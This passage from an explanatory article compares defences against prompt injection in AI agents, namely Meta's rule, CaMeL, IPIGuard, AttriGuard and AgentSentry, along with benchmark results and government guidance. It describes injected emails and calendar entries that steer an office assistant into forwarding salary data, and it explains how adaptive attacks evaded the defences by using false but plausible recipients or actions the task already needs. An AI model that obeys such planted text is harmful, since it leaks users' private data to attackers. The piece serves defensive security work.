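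Like the lethal trifecta, the rule is valuable because a developer can apply it without measuring how the model behaves. But trusted colleagues forward strangers' messages, so a payload can still arrive from an approved sender. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't prevent less serious results of an injection, such as false information in an answer.

A harder problem is that companies buy agents for work that needs all three properties. Meta says some of the most sought-after uses don't fit its approach well, such as background processes, where stopping for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Splitting the work can help. Meta suggests that an agent could use the internet first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. OpenAI describes a coding agent that can read a private repository, run tests and propose a fix, but can't put the fix into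 production.

The office assistant could likewise prepare an email with the spreadsheet attached and leave it for the user to send. This restricts only the final step and keeps the assistant's access broad. The burden on the user is small for one email but grows with the number of emails, and would be large for two hundred.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide an agent between two models. One model plans and never sees untrusted content, while the other reads untrusted content and has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, sets out how CaMeL works:

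1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program specifies which tools to call and in what order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, such as a date or an address, the interpreter gives the text to the reading model. It stores the answer without showing it to the planning model.
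4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a security policy.

If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter can block it or ask the user to confirm it, as TechSpot explains.

When the user asks for a summary of the morning's email, the program fetches the messages, has the reading model summarise them and displays the result. The program contains no instruction to send mail. The stranger's message may fool the reading model, but that model can't send anything or change the program. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also concludes, from a formal analysis of this two-model design, that an injection can't add a tool call.

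Separation alone is not enough when the user wants to send something. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the salary spreadsheet to a new payroll contractor, using the address in the contractor's email. The program includes a legitimate send call, but the address comes from untrusted text. An attacker who can influence that text may get the reading model to return a different address.

The tags record that the address came from an outside email and that only the finance team may read the spreadsheet, so the interpreter can block sending the spreadsheet to that address. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a policy stops confidential documents from going to unauthorised recipients even if the reading model extracted the recipients' addresses from a poisoned source.

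Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that he had seen alarmingly little progress in two and a half years and that CaMeL finally changed that. His enthusiasm makes sense because the protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so a new kind of payload is no more able to add a tool call than an old one.

Gaps remain when untrusted data determines which action a program takes. The planning model might write a program that sends the spreadsheet if the contractor's email confirms that she has signed her contract, and a reminder if it doesn't. Nothing from the email appears in the send call, but the email determines whether the call happens. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that tags that follow data but not such decisions are insufficient for some programs. The interpreter could treat everything that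 depends on the decision as untrusted, but it would then block more legitimate work.

The planning model also can't write a program in advance for some requests. If the user says "do what my accountant asks in her email", the model can't plan the steps without reading the email, and reading it would break the separation.

CaMeL also can't guarantee that a summary is accurate. A model that reads untrusted text but has no tools could still repeat a fake task like the one in Barracuda's invoice email.

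### What CaMeL costs

He, Zhu and colleagues ran CaMeL with two models against four static attacks. None succeeded in any of the 882 combinations of user task and attacker goal. With no attack present, CaMeL reduced the number of tasks completed, out of 92, from 53 to 35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 55 to 34 for Llama 3.3 70B. The average run on Gemini took 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 without it.

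*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) is more favourable to CaMeL. It calls the drop in completed tasks "comparatively modest" and says the drop should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Losing 18 of 53 tasks is not modest, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 are well behind today's best models, so the loss may be smaller now. He, Zhu and colleagues were also comparing CaMeL with their own product, although they report using CaMeL's recommended settings.

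CaMeL looks better when attacks are common. Under the two stronger attacks, the CaMeL agent completed about 42% of its users' tasks. The undefended Gemini agent completed 31% to 33%, because it often worked on the attacker's tasks instead. But most agents will rarely read a payload, so CaMeL's loss on ordinary tasks matters more to most users.

IPIGuard recovers much of the lost usefulness with a looser design. It also plans the agent's actions before it sees untrusted content, but it lets the agent use any tool that only reads. The office assistant could open the salary spreadsheet at any time but couldn't send it unless the plan included sending. IPIGuard completed 68 of the 92 tasks on Gemini, partly because a fixed plan stopped the model from pausing to ask the user what time it was. The four attacks succeeded 3.4% of the time on average.

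### AttriGuard and the cause of an action

CaMeL locks in the agent's actions before the agent reads anything. AttriGuard lets the agent read and plan freely, then tests whether the user's request or the retrieved text caused each tool call.

Suppose the assistant proposes to forward the spreadsheet. AttriGuard intercepts the call and uses a language model to rewrite the retrieved text so that it keeps the facts but sounds less like instructions. It then reruns the agent with the same request and action history, but with the rewritten text in place of the original. If the agent no longer proposes to forward the spreadsheet, the stranger's wording was probably the cause, so AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

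If the user had asked the agent to send the spreadsheet to the finance director, the agent would probably propose the call again after the rewriting, and AttriGuard would allow it. A call that exactly matches the original passes automatically. If the tool is the same but the details differ, a second language model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. AttriGuard doesn't ask the agent to explain its actions because a hijacked agent could invent a plausible reason.

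Running the agent on the rewritten text all the time would be simpler, but the rewriting loses details that the agent needs. When He, Zhu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1-mini, the agent completed 62% of ordinary tasks, down from 71%.

No static attack succeeded against AttriGuard in tests on AgentDojo with four models. The tests excluded 62 of the 944 attack cases, those in which the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer or the user had left the decision to untrusted content. With AttriGuard, the Llama agent completed 50 ordinary tasks, down from 55 without it, while the Gemini agent completed 62, up from 53. The Gemini improvement may not come from the defence itself, since AttriGuard also adds an instruction about how to group tool calls. Runs took nearly three times as long as without a defence.

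The team then gave an automated attacker a description of AttriGuard and let it see which calls AttriGuard had blocked. The attacker had up to 200 tries to revise its injection in each of 61 cases. It succeeded in four cases on Gemini (6.6%) and six on Llama (9.8%). On Gemini, the same attacker beat a detector called PromptArmor in 18 cases and another defence, MELON, in 50. Raising the limit to 500 tries didn't help it against AttriGuard.

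This is a demanding test, because the attacker knew the defence and kept adapting to it. But the team used a stronger level of rewriting here than in its main experiments, so a developer can't expect both the 6.6% and the 62 completed tasks from the same configuration. The team also left CaMeL out of the adaptive test, so the test doesn't show whether AttriGuard gives up any security relative to CaMeL in exchange for completing more tasks.

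### AgentSentry and attacks that unfold slowly

A payload may sit in the agent's context for several steps before it has any effect. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed *AgentSentry* for such cases. Each time a tool returns new content, the system saves the state of the session and repeats the agent's next decision without carrying anything out.

One repeat replaces the user's request with a fixed question about whether the content tries to control the agent. The answer quotes any passages that do, and AgentSentry removes them. Another repeat restores the user's request and shows the agent the cleaned content. A simple subtraction then measures how much the proposed action depends on the removed passages:

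dependence = share of repeats that propose the action with the original content − share that propose it with the cleaned content

With one repeat of each kind, each share is either 0 or 1. Forwarding the spreadsheet would score 1 − 0 = 1, because the agent no longer proposes it when the stranger's instruction is removed. Fetching the next email would score 1 − 1 = 0, because the user's request is enough to explain it.

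In one of the team's examples, a user asked an agent to arrange a lunch, and a calendar entry contained instructions to read and forward private email. The agent looked up a contact and created the lunch event, and both actions scored 0. The third action it proposed, reading the user's unread mail, scored 1. AgentSentry withheld that action, and the agent finished arranging the lunch.

AgentSentry also looks for trends over three consecutive steps and records actions that earlier content was meant to trigger. When it detects a takeover, it continues the task with the cleaned content instead of stopping. In a test in AgentDojo's office environment, stopping at each alarm blocked just as many attacks but cut the share of user tasks completed under attack from 92% to 55%.

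Zhang and colleagues tested the AgentSentry defence on three models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max, with 949 static attacks on each. None succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39% per model. AgentSentry interfered with two to five of 97 harmless tasks. On the harmless tasks, Qwen3-Max took 2.2 times as long and used 2.5 times as many tokens as it did without a defence.

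The experiment covered less than "three attack families across four environments" might suggest. The published percentages fit totals of 665, 140 and 144 attacks:

665 + 140 + 144 = 949

Those are the numbers of cases in the office and Slack environments combined, in the travel agency, and in the bank. Each family of attack therefore seems to have run in only one or two environments, so AgentSentry may never have been tested against, for example, the travel agency's attacks in the bank.

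Longer tasks were harder to protect. In 96 workflows with up to 24 retrieved items, 11 attacks succeeded (11.5%). Half of these workflows tested whether an attacker could make the agent send too much information to the right person. For example, the office assistant might use the correct tool to email a report to the finance director, as requested, but add material from unrelated files. Seven of these 48 attacks succeeded, compared with 43 when the team turned off the trend check.

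The team also built 36 attack variants aimed at AgentSentry's own mechanisms. Nineteen worked on an undefended agent, and two of those still worked with AgentSentry on. The sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 33%. The variants also appear to have been fixed rather than generated by a search that learns from each failure, so AttriGuard was tested against a more persistent attacker.

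### When another team repeats the test

Zhang and colleagues also tested AttriGuard and got worse results than its developers had. The rows below use the Gemini and Qwen3-Max results, with running times measured under attack.

| Defence | Tested by | Model | Static attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed, with no defence in brackets | Running time compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
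| CaMeL | He, Zhu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 35 of 92 (53) | 14 times |
| AttriGuard | He, Zhu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 62 of 92 (53) | 2.8 times |
| AttriGuard | Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 7.3% | 74 of 97 (83) | 2.0 times |
| AgentSentry | Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 0% | 78 of 97 (83) | 1.9 times |

Part of the disagreement may come from the 62 cases that He, Zhu and colleagues excluded. Zhang and colleagues kept the full set, and the percentages imply that AttriGuard let through 34 attacks on GPT-4o, 12 on GPT-3.5-turbo and 55 on Qwen3-Max. Each total is below 62, so the exclusions could in principle explain the whole gap. The different models could also explain it, or Zhang and colleagues may have configured AttriGuard less well than its developers would. Each team found that its own system worked best, so an independent test of both would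 be more convincing.

The retest also matters for the problem of habitual approval. AttriGuard interfered with 23 of 97 harmless tasks on Qwen3-Max, compared with four for AgentSentry. He, Zhu and colleagues suggest asking the user about suspicious calls instead of blocking them. For someone who gives an assistant 20 tasks a day, those rates would mean

20 × 23 ÷ 97 ≈ 4.7 tasks with a false alarm a day for AttriGuard

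20 × 4 ÷ 97 ≈ 0.8 for AgentSentry

Someone who sees almost five false alarms every day will probably stop reading them.

### When the attacker uses an action the task needs

Both systems failed when the attacker's goal was close to the user's. All the adaptive attacks that beat AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. An agent doing research might open that page anyway, so the visit can pass as part of the user's task. The two attacks that beat AgentSentry presented a false recipient as a plausible fact rather than an instruction. AgentSentry removes text that tries to control the agent, but it doesn't check whether the remaining facts are true.

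In the payroll contractor example, the user has asked the assistant to send her the spreadsheet, and an email gives a false address for her. The false address contains no command to detect, and removing the send tool would make the task impossible. AttriGuard and AgentSentry might both let the assistant send the spreadsheet to that address, because the user asked for it to be sent.

CaMeL is better suited to this case because it tracks where the address came from rather than whether the text resembles an instruction. But the contractor's genuine address would also arrive in an outside email, so CaMeL would have to block that too or ask the user. A list of contacts the company has already verified could confirm the genuine address without asking the user. Using both a narrow recipient list and a check on the data's origin protects this task better than either would alone.

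Checking what caused an agent's action won't help if the user told the agent to follow instructions that an attacker can change. He, Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an outsider can edit. The agent would be following the user's request even when it carried out tasks the outsider had added. The only remaining protection is to limit what the agent can do while completing the list.

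### What governments advise

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised developers to rely more on safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions, because he doubts that anyone can fully fix prompt injection. He also warned buyers about products that claim to "stop" it. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be a poor choice for it. He fears a repeat of the decade of SQL injection breaches that followed when companies built databases into their websites without protecting them.

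Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on AI agents, which the US National Security Agency announced on 30 April 2026 (NSA, 2026) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced the next day (CISA, 2026). The guidance covers many risks besides prompt injection, including agents that misunderstand their goals. Its central recommendation is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

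The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake would do serious damage, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. They also advise organisations to give agents limited access at first and expand it gradually, and to prioritise reversibility over efficiency. These recommendations are sensible, but the guidance does not measure how much each one reduces successful attacks.

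Taken literally, the advice would rule out the office assistant in its original form, because salary records are sensitive. Many businesses will find this too strict, since they want an assistant to handle private mail and files. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more encouraging in July, when it listed prompt injection among the dangers of agents with tools but urged organisations to keep exploring and adopting AI to improve their security. A business that goes ahead could still follow most of the guidance by starting with summaries and adding files and outgoing mail later, each with its own limits.

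David C also recommends logging tool calls, including failed ones. Attackers will probably need several tries to refine an injection, so a failed call may be the first sign of an attack. If the office assistant's software refuses to send the salary spreadsheet to a stranger, someone should investigate why the assistant tried to send it.
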